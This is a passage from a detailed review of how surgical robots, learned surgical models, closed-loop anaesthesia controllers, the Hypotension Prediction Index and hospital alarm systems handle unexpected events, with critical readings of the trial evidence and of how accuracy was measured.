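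The team also removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no cameras on the instruments, and a third had no extra training of the high-level policy while the robot was running. A fourth used a single end-to-end model instead of the two levels. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two-level design makes the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

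The robot succeeded in all eight trials, but eight are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. It performed only the clipping and cutting, although ZME Science wrote that it had removed gallbladders. Someone has to free the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue first, and the robot paused whenever a person had to load a clip or change a tool. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved the instruments less and did so more smoothly.

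### What kinds of events the robot met

The disturbances in the experiment included differences in anatomy, blood-like dye and changes in the robot's starting position, according to DOTmed. They were much more limited than suggested by Axel Krieger, who leads the research and told The Robot Report that the work is "like teaching a robot to navigate any road, in any condition". The table classifies these and other disturbances by what the training data contained.

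| Disturbance | Kind of event for SRT-H | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp or misaligned gripper | Foreseen | Operators staged these failures and recorded recoveries |
| Different starting position | Foreseen | The recoveries start from unusual instrument positions |
| Clip applier reaching for both tubes | Foreseen or a changed form | The data include misplaced instruments, though perhaps not this error |
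| New organ with two separate tubes | Changed form | The organ looks different, but the steps are the same |
| Red dye imitating blood | Changed form | The training data had no such appearance |
| Artery with an extra branch | Unforeseen | The team excluded such organs, and no step deals with a third tube |

The test with red dye is the best evidence of flexibility, because the robot performed well even though nobody had trained it on that appearance. But the dye changed only the colour of the scene, not the correct action. Real bleeding might require the robot to stop clipping and compress a vessel.

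An extra branch of the artery would have made the test much harder, but Hansen and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of organs in which the artery branched or crossed the duct. If the team selected the eight test organs in the same way, the result applies only to the other 90%. Surgeons cannot exclude patients with this anatomy, and bile duct injuries usually happen because the surgeon mistakes one tube for another.

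### The claim about logic-based methods

Kim and colleagues write that existing logic-based and conventional end-to-end methods have difficulty with long tasks on variable tissue. They tested an end-to-end model, but none of their four reduced versions was logic-based, so the experiment does not support their claim about logic-based methods.

Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, point out that planning-based systems depend on well-chosen parameters and, with the wrong ones, usually fail when the needle is in a new position. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SutureBot*, consider earlier suturing systems precise but often poor at recovering from errors. One of these systems, Krieger's STAR, combined planning with a hand-written state machine, which lists the stages and the conditions for moving between them. It needed specially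 marked tissue and followed a predetermined plan.

These criticisms of particular systems come from researchers who build learned ones. STAR's markers mainly solved a perception problem, and a state machine could just as well take its facts from a neural network. A robot that follows written rules can also change its plan, as the peg-and-ring robot did. In 2022, STAR performed keyhole surgery on a live pig, which is a harder setting than a dead organ, although the markers helped.

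SRT-H's learned upper level could easily be tested against written rules, because its 17 steps always come in the same order. A written list could supply the task instructions, moving to the next step when an image classifier confirms that a clip is in place. Written conditions could trigger the corrections, for example when the gripper has closed but the gallbladder is not in it. With the low-level policy unchanged, any difference in results would come from the upper level. The written version would probably keep the steps in order at least as well as the learned one. It might have more trouble deciding that a gripper is a few millimetres too far to the left, because that is hard to define in advance.

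A broader comparison would need to give both systems the same robot, instruments and perception, and assign organs to them at random. The people writing rules would need the same list of failures as the people recording demonstrations, and about as much time. Otherwise one side starts with 5,155 examples of recovery and the other with none. Someone who built neither system should choose the disturbances, including some that neither the rules nor the data cover. The researchers should count dangerous actions and unnecessary stops as well as completed tasks, since stopping at an extra branch is better than cutting it.

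### Suturing on a practice pad

Suturing requires finer movements than clipping, and learned robots are less reliable at it. Haworth and colleagues recorded 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through a wound in a soft practice pad and tying a knot, including 454 recoveries from failures. They describe a method for collecting recoveries in which researchers run an early version of the robot to see where it fails, then record how a person corrects each failure. This method can add examples of failures that nobody had imagined, but only those that happen on the practice pad.

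Each model attempted ten sutures, with the needle in varying positions. A user marked where the needle should enter and leave by selecting two points on the endoscope image. The team also put invisible ultraviolet marks at those points to measure the error afterwards without giving the robot an extra cue.

| Model | Needle through both sides | Needle and thread pulled through | Average entry error |
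|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, no target points | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.2 mm |
| ACT, with target points | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 mm |
| π0, no target points | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.9 mm |
| π0, with target points | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.0 mm |

The target points clearly improved precision, but they did not make either model more likely to complete the stitch. In this test, π0, a large vision-language-action model with extensive pretraining on general images and text, was less reliable than ACT, a smaller model without such pretraining. The general pretraining evidently did not make up for having few training examples of pulling a thread through a wound.

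When a step failed, someone reset the equipment by hand before the next one. The scores for separate steps therefore don't show whether the robot could have continued without the reset.

### A suturing system that hands back control

Empleo and colleagues built a suturing system that estimates its own uncertainty. It consists of several diffusion policies, learned models that start with a random movement and refine it in $K$ steps:

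$$a_{k-1}=\alpha\big(a_k-\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o,a_k,k)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)\big)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, $a_k$ is the current version of the movement, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is a neural network's estimate of the noise still in it. The last term adds a little new noise at each step, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the scale of the changes. After the last step, $a_0$ is the movement the robot should make.

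The team trained an ensemble of policies on expert demonstrations of needle insertion. The system measures novelty by how much the policies disagree. A calibration test sets the threshold, and when disagreement exceeds it, the system returns control to the surgeon.

In a simulator, the researchers dropped the needle, moved the camera and moved the phantom. They report that the system corrected its movements after these disturbances and could detect situations outside its training data. Moving the camera or phantom changes a familiar scene. A dropped needle could be an unforeseen event for policies that had only learned to insert one, even though the researchers planned it.

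Disagreement between policies is an imperfect sign of danger. Two policies may produce different but equally good paths around an obstacle, and the surgeon then gets control back unnecessarily. A worse error can occur if all the policies learned from demonstrations in which the tissue was healthy, because they may then agree on a movement that tears fragile tissue.

Empleo and colleagues therefore added a safety filter that works even if the policies agree on a dangerous movement. It is a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive while the needle is inside a permitted region and zero at the boundary. In its usual form, the filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the learned policy proposed:

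$$v=\arg\min_{v'}\lVert v'-v_{\text{learned}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\nabla h(x)^\top v'\ge-\lambda\,h(x)$$

If $h$ is the distance to the boundary and $\lambda$ is 2 per second, a needle 10 millimetres away may approach the boundary at up to 20 millimetres per second. At 1 millimetre, the limit is 2 millimetres per second, and at the boundary it is zero. In the simulator, the filter kept the robot inside the region when the policies proposed unsafe movements, such as pulling the needle out in a way that would tear the wound.

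This hybrid system has two protections with different gaps. The uncertainty estimate doesn't require a list of dangers, but it can miss a danger. The filter has a mathematical guarantee, but people have to place the boundary, and the guarantee assumes that the robot can track the velocity it receives. If the tissue moves and the boundary does not, the needle can tear the tissue even when the robot stays within the filter's limits.

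### General robot models on surgical tasks

*SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models on eight simulated tasks. The researchers adapted each model to the simulator using more than 800 recorded runs, then gave it 50 attempts at each task. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
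| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Touch tissue to cauterise it | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the right part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Move an object to a set place | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Put gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

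Only one of the 200 attempts to put gauze on a bleeding site succeeded. The needle was also difficult for every model because none learned to turn the gripper to fit its thin, curved shape.

These failures reflect an ordinary lack of skill, since the tasks were in the training data. Training on several tasks at once accounts for part of the problem. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after training on all the tasks at that level, but it succeeded in 82% of attempts after training on that task alone. π0.5 also did noticeably worse when told to "lift" the gauze instead of "pick up" the gauze.

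A program generated the training runs by adapting preset trajectories to the position of each object. A simple scripted procedure could therefore do these tasks when it had exact positions from the simulator, while the learned models had to work from images. This is not a fair comparison, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lies in perceiving the scene and controlling the gripper rather than in deciding what to do.

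### A humanoid in a digital replica of an operating room

Zhang, Lu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (*ActOR*, 2026) used digital replicas of two real operating rooms to test a humanoid robot that clears up after surgery. The robot fetches objects or throws used supplies into a bin, with no patient or staff present. Cameras on the wall and the robot's head supply a shared record of the objects in the room and their positions. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads this record and chooses among preprogrammed skills, such as walking to an object or picking it up.

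Each of these movement skills has a written test of success. Walking, for example, succeeds if the robot ends up within 0.85 metres of the target. When a skill fails, the language model receives the updated record and can retry, change its approach or skip the object. For comparison, the team also ran the same system with each attempt ending at the first failure.

Without added disturbances, the system succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts with replanning and 28 of 60 without it. When the team then disturbed every attempt in one of three ways, successes dropped to 31 with replanning and 5 without it.

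| Disturbance | Success with replanning | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops 1 to 2 metres short | 15 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Target moves at least half a metre | 11 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| First grasp is 5 to 8 centimetres off | 5 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

Replanning helped a great deal, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of simple retrying, which a written rule could trigger without a language model. All three disturbances were foreseen. The written tests can detect them, and the model's instructions include rules for handling failures.

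The low score for bad grasps is surprising because the robot made its second attempt without the artificial error. Perhaps the first attempt knocked some objects over or pushed them out of reach. A bad grasp could also go unnoticed. The system counts an object as grasped if the gripper stops before closing completely, so closing on the neighbouring bottle would also count as a successful grasp.

The team also put a real robot in a mock operating room, where it had to find a bottle and throw it away. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. In five of the six failures, the vision model missed the bottle or misidentified it, and in the sixth, the robot failed to grasp it. In a simulated test that also hid targets from the robot's own camera, perception caused only one failure in 60 attempts. The tasks were not identical, but the simulation probably made objects too easy to recognise.

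In other trials, the researchers moved the bin or added a bottle while the robot was working, and in the successful runs it adjusted its plan. The robot had up to 30 minutes per attempt in the main experiments. That is reasonable for clearing away a bottle, but a robot assisting during a haemorrhage would need to recover much faster.

### What a simulator can and cannot vary

A simulator can repeat a situation with only one thing changed. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of their system with the same rooms, starting positions and disturbances, so the difference in success did not come from one version having easier attempts. An organ cannot be reused this way once a robot has cut it. A simulator can also vary the lighting, camera angle and needle position thousands of times, and let a robot make mistakes that would be unacceptable in an animal.

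Suppose $\theta$ contains everything the simulator can vary. Engineers draw $N$ settings at random and calculate the success rate

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(\theta_i)$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A larger $N$ makes the estimate more precise, but it does not add anything to $\theta$. If the simulator has no variable for gas in a vein, a million runs will not include an embolism. Random combinations can still surprise the engineers, for example when dim light and an unusual needle position together cause a failure that neither causes alone. But each ingredient has to be there already.

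Simulators with simplified physics also leave out some events. Sun and colleagues replaced the simulator's calculation of contact forces because it handled soft objects poorly. In their version, the gripper holds an object once the position and movement meet set conditions. They based these conditions on real observations, but simulating gauze that slips because it is soaked with blood would require another condition.

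A simulator can also learn its behaviour from video, so people don't have to specify every way tissue moves. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) compares a one-camera version of SRT-H in such a simulator with the same model on a real robot. The success rates were almost identical over nine trials, three for each of three gallbladder tasks. Failures in the simulator included missing the duct with the scissors and cutting the wrong tube. Nine trials are few, but the agreement is encouraging after the implausible videos that a general model produced. Like any other learned system, a learned simulator is weak on rare events, and it has little basis for predicting an embolism if its training videos contained none.

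### From dead tissue to a live animal

A dead organ does not bleed if the robot cuts the wrong vessel or move with each breath. ZME Science also mentions unexpected anatomy and fogged lenses among the difficulties of live surgery. In the recordings for SRT-H, a clamp stopped bile from leaking out of the duct, a third robot arm held the organ almost vertical, and the endoscope stayed still. These measures made the recordings consistent but removed many of the things that go wrong in surgery.

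The hardware would also need to change. The instrument cameras are too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery, according to ZME Science. Water and blood can also damage the cameras, which is why *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) left SRT-H's predecessor out of a gallbladder test. A robot with only an endoscope would have less information about depth, so it may not repeat the eight successes.

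Another team has since tested a learned policy in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes removing the appendix from four rabbits in one day. In three of them, the policy moved the instruments from the first approach through the cut, which it made by heating the tissue with a high-frequency current (electrosurgery). The instrument's jaw stayed closed, as it should, throughout the 10.8 seconds of recorded cutting.

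In the fourth rabbit, the robot's left arm was in an awkward configuration when the surgeon handed over control. A runtime monitor that enforces joint limits stopped the run before the policy could act. The written limit worked without any diagnosis of the problem, and stopping was safe because the operation could wait and a surgeon was there to continue it.

The surgeon also had a considerable role in the other three operations. They placed the instruments, pressed a key to signal the next phase to the policy, and could take back control at any time. The experiment is evidence that a learned policy can handle living, moving tissue for a short time under close supervision. It is much weaker evidence of situation awareness, because the surgeon supplied an important part of the comprehension.

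None of these experiments tested how a robot responds when the patient deteriorates. SRT-H's high-level policy works from endoscope images and has no access to blood pressure or exhaled carbon dioxide. If gas entered a vein while the robot was placing the second clip, the images might look normal and the next instruction would be to place the third. The robot would need a connection to the anaesthesia monitor. It would also need a way to stop the gas, or at least to stop operating and alert the team, because SRT-H learned only the 17 surgical steps and small corrections to the position of its instruments.

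## Trials with patients

In trials with patients, machines have mostly done narrower jobs than the robots in the laboratory. They adjust the dose of an anaesthetic, warn of low blood pressure, or help control-room staff monitor many operations at once. Any patient can have an unplanned event, but researchers decide beforehand which patients to include, and they report results mainly as averages, which a single emergency barely affects.

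### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Closed-loop controllers for anaesthesia are the best-tested rule-based machines in the operating room. Most dose propofol, a sleep-inducing drug, according to the bispectral index (BIS). The BIS measures brain activity on a scale from 0 to 100 and falls as anaesthesia deepens, and the usual target is 40 to 60.

In a trial at several hospitals, *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (2015), the controller kept the index in this range for 84.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for anaesthetists. The anaesthetists also had help from a machine, a pump that worked out the infusion rate from the drug concentration they chose. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* (2024) compared automatic with manual control in 120 children at three centres. The controller kept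 the index in range for 79.9% of the time and the anaesthetists for 73.6%, a difference of about six minutes in a 90-minute operation. The anaesthesia was too light for a median of 5.3% of the time under automatic control and 10.1% under manual control.

Another controller dosed three drugs at once: propofol for sedation, remifentanil for pain and rocuronium to relax the muscles. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023) reports that anaesthesia was adequate 87.2% of the time under automatic control and 65.2% under manual control. The manual figure is lower than in the other trials, probably because sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation all counted towards it. Patients in both groups took about the same time to wake up.

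These trials are good evidence that a controller can keep an index of anesthetic depth steady during ordinary surgery. They are weaker evidence that it responds well to unexpected events, partly because its performance is scored with the same index it uses to set the dose. Ketamine, for example, can raise the index without making the patient more awake. The controller would then give more propofol than necessary, and the minutes that followed would count as a success.

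A small study of sedation in intensive care, *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (2018), also reports how long its two controllers were active. One was active 93% of the time, leaving about 24 minutes per patient without automatic control, and the other was active 99% of the time, leaving about 4 minutes. Average sedation was similar with either controller and with manual dosing. The percentages do not show whether a nurse switched the controller off or a sensor fell off the patient's forehead. The reasons for those 24 minutes would be more useful than average sedation for judging how a machine handles unexpected events.

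### A learned warning of low blood pressure

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), a product of Edwards Lifesciences, is a learned system that aims at projection, the highest of Endsley's levels. It analyses the shape of the arterial pressure wave and estimates the risk that mean arterial pressure, the average over the heartbeat, will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe it as a logistic regression. Such a model has the general form

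$$\text{HPI}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

where each $x$ is a feature of the pressure wave and training sets the weights $\beta$. The monitor sounds an alarm at 85. If the value stays there for 40 seconds, a window opens that suggests treatment. Patients whose blood pressure falls during surgery have more kidney and heart damage afterwards, so anaesthetists would welcome a few minutes' notice.

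The early trials had conflicting results on whether the index reduces hypotension. In 2020, Wijnberge and colleagues found less hypotension in a trial with 60 patients, while Maheshwari and colleagues found no reduction among 214. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* repeats Maheshwari's suggestion that anaesthetists may not have followed the alerts because the warning was too short or the treatment plan too complex, or may have ignored them. *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* (2024) called the trial results contradictory and the clinical benefit uncertain.

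*Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms* (2020) reported high accuracy in 305 patients. The AUROC was 0.93 five minutes before hypotension and 0.84 fifteen minutes before. Sensitivity and specificity at five minutes were both 86%, but they were calculated at a threshold of 30, far below the 85 at which the alarm sounds.

### How the choice of data inflated the accuracy

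The editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (2022) pointed to an implausible result in the paper that introduced the index. At one threshold, the specificity for hypotension 15 minutes ahead was 100%, meaning that every patient who reached that threshold would develop hypotension. Blood pressure often falls because of blood loss or something the surgeon does, and it is hard to see how a pressure wave could contain signs of that 15 minutes earlier.

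Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, proposed that the selection of data had inflated the index's measured performance. The original validation compared moments before hypotension with moments of clearly normal pressure and excluded a grey zone between them. In data from Rellum and colleagues, about 27 of every 100 alerts at a mean pressure of 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension. If a researcher excluded the other 73 because the pressure was neither low nor clearly normal, the alert would appear never to be wrong.

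The same selection can distort what a model learns. If low-normal pressure occurs in the training data only before hypotension, the current pressure becomes an almost perfect predictor, and subtler features of the wave add little to the prediction. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the index may have learned almost exclusively from mean pressure. The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (2025) reports a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the current mean pressure had an absolute value of 0.99.

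A correlation that close matters because the AUROC depends only on the order in which a test ranks the cases. If the index always rises when the mean pressure (MAP) falls, then

$$P(\text{HPI}_{\text{event}}>\text{HPI}_{\text{no event}})=P(\text{MAP}_{\text{event}}<\text{MAP}_{\text{no event}})$$

The left side is the AUROC of the index, and the right side is the AUROC of the ordinary pressure reading. An index that exactly tracks the current pressure therefore predicts only as well as the pressure itself, however complex its formula. Such an index would support the anaesthetist's perception of the current pressure, even though it is presented as a projection of future pressure.

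### The comparison with a simple threshold

To be useful in practice, the index must do better than a blood pressure alarm with a slightly higher limit. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, compared the two in 100 patients and found no advantage for the index. Rellum and colleagues made the same comparison in 91 patients in Amsterdam, who had 448 episodes of hypotension. Clinicians could not see the index during these operations, so it did not influence treatment.

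| Alert | Average warning | Alerts followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or more, immediate | 2.4 min | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| Mean pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 min | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| Mean pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 min | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Mean pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 min | 20.5% | 3.0% |

The index was clearly more reliable than the pressure alarm when it had to stay high for 40 seconds. But when Rellum and colleagues applied the same delay to the pressure alarm, the differences largely disappeared. Most of the advantage therefore came from the delay, which any monitor could apply to an ordinary pressure reading.

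The warning times are short partly because the analysis counted an alert as correct only if it lasted until the hypotension began. The confidence intervals are far too narrow for 91 patients. The interval for the 55.6% in the table, for example, runs from 55.4% to 55.8%. This width probably reflects the 2,000 repetitions of a resampling procedure instead of the variation between patients. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the similarity of the two alarms is still convincing because Mulder and colleagues also found it in other patients.

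Rellum and colleagues also tried a forecast that extends the recent trend in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{MAP}}(t+n)=2\,\text{MAP}(t)-\text{MAP}(t-n)$$

With $n$ set to five minutes, simple extrapolation missed 95.9% of the episodes. It cannot give the long warning claimed for the index, probably because blood pressure during surgery rarely follows a straight line for ten minutes.

The developers have answered the criticism with a new analysis, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024). They acknowledge that the original validation excluded the grey zone and that an algorithm in clinical use needs testing on realistic data. They reanalysed nine earlier studies with two methods, including the original comparison of selected cases. Four of the ten researchers work for Edwards. Another, Denise Veelo, is also the senior author of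 the Amsterdam comparison, so the two groups overlap. Better analysis of old recordings can settle how accurate the index is, but a trial is needed to establish whether patients benefit from it.

### Less hypotension, but no better outcomes

*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports HYT, by far the largest trial of the index, which ran at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. In one group, anaesthetists followed a treatment plan whenever the index exceeded 80. In the other, they followed local practice, which ranged from basic blood pressure monitoring to devices that measure the heart's output. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients with the index (6.1%) and 32 of 458 without it (7.0%). Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% of patients with the index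 and 29.7% of those without it.

The result is uncertain. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but the rate under ordinary care was already 7%, and the confidence interval extends from a 46% lower risk to a 49% higher one. They did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the plan. A larger share of patients in the index group received drugs to raise blood pressure (89.1% against 76.9%), so the alerts or the plan evidently changed the treatment. Without the pressure readings, nobody can tell whether the extra drugs failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without protecting the kidneys.

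Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Using the index shortened the time with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes but made no clear difference to kidney injury, complications or deaths. These two findings come largely from different patients, so they do not show that preventing hypotension has no benefit. The 917 patients in HYT make up 70% of those in the complications analysis but were not included in the blood pressure analysis. The blood pressure results also have a high risk of bias, because anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and may have watched them more closely.

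*Year in Review 2025* describes a newer trial, in which Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery. Those with the index had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the other group. These numbers are too small to rule out a reduction in kidney injury.

Most of these trials changed two things at once, since patients with the index also got a stricter treatment plan. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* (2025) describes a German pilot trial in jaw and face surgery that can separate the two effects. It had three groups of about 25 patients each, one with ordinary care, one with a treatment plan alone and one with both the plan and the index. The combination reduced hypotension. A larger trial of this design, with a delayed pressure alarm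 in a fourth group, would show whether the machine-learned part of the index adds any benefit.

The treatment plan in HYT also shows how little such a system covers, as it includes only fluid, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. Almost two thirds of the operations were keyhole procedures, where gas in a vein could cause a sudden fall in blood pressure. With Li's patient, the alarm would probably have sounded as the pressure fell, but the plan would have directed the anaesthetist to the drugs rather than the gas pump.

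### A control room for 59 operating rooms

A blood pressure index alerts an anaesthetist who is already with the patient. The TECTONICS trial in St. Louis tested whether it helps to have a second team monitor many operations remotely. Software raised alerts from live data, and a learned model estimated each patient's risk of complications. An anaesthetist in the control room then decided which alerts warranted a call. An earlier pilot, *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, explains that alerts are filtered this way because clinicians tire of them and start to ignore them.

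*Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 35,302 patients with telemedicine support and 36,625 without it. In both groups, 1.8% died within 30 days. Rates of respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium were also almost identical.

With so many patients, the trial is strong evidence that the service did not noticeably change average outcomes at this hospital. It is much weaker evidence about the alerts themselves, because the control room passed on alerts for only 2,044 of the patients with support. Suppose that 5% of those patients would have died without a call and that the calls saved one in five of them. That would be a large benefit, about 20 lives, but it would lower the death rate of the whole group by only 3%, which is well within the confidence interval of 13% fewer deaths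 to 16% more. In a sample of calls, clinicians also followed the advice only about half of the time.

The trial had no real comparison group for the most dangerous events. The control room also monitored the other patients, and its staff could call the operating room if someone was in imminent danger, for instance because no anaesthetic was reaching the patient. They contacted the operating room about alerts for 238 of these patients. Withholding such a call would have been indefensible, but allowing it made any benefit of the service in a sudden emergency available to both groups.

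### Surgical AI and robots in their first patients

AI that interprets surgical video is at a much earlier stage. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, ran several models live during three gallbladder operations. The journal version, *Early-stage clinical evaluation of real-time artificial intelligence assistance for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (2024), describes this as a demonstration of technical feasibility and adds the views of clinicians and others on possible uses. Models that had worked on recordings could also deliver their output during surgery. Three operations without a comparison group cannot show whether the output improved decisions, and they are unlikely to include a rare complication.

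A randomised trial in Toronto involves ten surgeons or trainees and 50 patients, according to its entry on the registry site TrialX. Surgeons in the AI group use two models that guide the dissection and help them reach the critical view of safety, in which the surgeon has exposed both tubes clearly enough to identify them before cutting. The main outcome is whether surgeons achieve such safety milestones. This is a sensible choice because bile duct injuries occur in only a few of every thousand operations, so 50 patients will probably have none. But a surgeon can reach a milestone more often without being any better prepared for unusual anatomy, such as the branched arteries that the developers of SRT-H excluded.

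Some companies have also begun to use more automated robots on patients, though the announcements need careful reading. *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European society of cataract surgeons (ESCRS), describes a robot from Horizon Surgical that has been in a first human trial. Its AI identifies the tissues of the eye in camera images and optical scans and guides the movements of the robot's arms. This comes close to a supervised autonomous step, depending on how much of each movement the surgeon commands. BriefGlance's *AI-Powered Robot Autopilot Used in World-First Spine Surgery* (2026), a promotional text, describes an operation in Virginia with a system that continuously tracks the vertebrae. Tracking and guidance do not amount to performing a step of the operation, despite the word "autopilot" in the title.

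Surgical Robotics Technology's *ForSight Robotics Announces World's First-in-Human Fully Robot-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports a different kind of first, an operation by a surgeon who used a robot. UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* reports another, in which surgeons remotely controlled humanoid robots to operate on animals. A useful report on supervised autonomy would list the movements the robot made without a command and each time the surgeon took over.

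### Rare events behind the averages

The average effect of a machine combines its effect in ordinary operations with its effect in rare events. If a fraction $p$ of patients have such an event, then

$$\bar\Delta=(1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,\Delta_{\text{rare}}$$

The second term is close to zero when $p$ is small, even if the machine fails completely. If 1 in 1,000 patients in the 2015 propofol trial had had an event that kept the bispectral index out of range for the whole operation, the controller's average of 84.1% would have fallen by less than 0.1 points. Ordinary differences between patients had a standard deviation of 9.5 points.

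Even a large trial can fail to detect deaths prevented in rare events. At the rate in the British survey, TECTONICS would have had about seven embolisms among the patients with support. If two of these patients would normally die and the control room saved both, the number of deaths would be 630 instead of 632, a difference that no statistical test could distinguish from chance.

Rare harms are hard to interpret when they appear in a trial. In HYT, three patients with the index had a cardiac arrest after surgery, compared with none without it. If the risk were the same in both groups, all three arrests would occur in the same group in a quarter of such trials. The difference justifies examining each case, including what the index showed and which drugs the patient received, but not concluding that the index is dangerous.

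Reports of overrides could make such examination routine. For each override, researchers would record the machine's readings, what it was doing, who took over and why. An entry such as "controller stopped because the surgeon suspected gas in a vein" would identify an event that the machine could not recognise, even if the patient recovered. Without such an entry, the recovery counts in the machine's favour, because trials normally analyse patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned. People sometimes take over from a machine that was right, however, so the number of overrides is not a direct count of machine errors.

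HYT excluded urgent operations, in which sudden bleeding and unstable circulation are more common, so its results do not apply to many of the patients who might most need a warning. After randomisation, the researchers excluded another 41 of 958 patients because their kidney data were missing. The groups differed by four kidney injuries, so the missing data could have changed the result, but statistical imputation of the missing values left it almost unchanged.

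The propofol trial with children excluded one patient whose operation lasted less than half an hour. The intensive care study excluded 2 of the 16 patients assigned to one controller because of a data recording fault. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing average sedation, but in routine use a patient still needs sedation when the operation ends early or the equipment fails.

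## Records of systems in routine use

Hospitals use machines on the urgent and unstable patients whom trials tend to exclude, so hospital records should contain more unplanned events than trial data. The records are less orderly, though, because nobody assigns patients to a comparison group at random, and staff write down only what they notice and have time to report.

### Alarms that nobody can answer

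The threshold alarm is probably the most common rule-based system in hospitals. Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, logged every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days in 2013. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Experts reviewed 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false, and some of the true ones needed no treatment.

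Nurses who hear many alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which resulted in a patient's death. Hospitals file these reports voluntarily, so the true number of events is almost certainly higher.

Changing alarm limits can reduce noise considerably. A cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center widened its heart rate limits and stopped sounding alarms for brief events that correct themselves. Audible alarms fell by 89%, with no reported harm from missed events. This result is encouraging, but one ward is too small a sample to rule out a rare missed emergency. Changing the limits also does not enable a monitor to distinguish a loose sampling line from an embolism.

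### Sedasys, a machine with a modest task

Sedasys, made by Johnson & Johnson, was a rule-based system for giving propofol. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2013 for healthy adults having colonoscopies or examinations of the upper gut. It monitored oxygen saturation, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient was responsive by prompting them through an earpiece to squeeze a vibrating handset. If the patient stopped responding or their breathing became too weak, the system reduced or stopped the drug on its own, but only a clinician could raise the dose.

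This division of labour is sensible because light sedation is one of the few treatments that a machine can usually stop without harm. Propofol wears off within minutes, and the patient wakes up. The machine did not need to identify why the oxygen was falling. But stopping the drug does not open a blocked airway, and the FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available.

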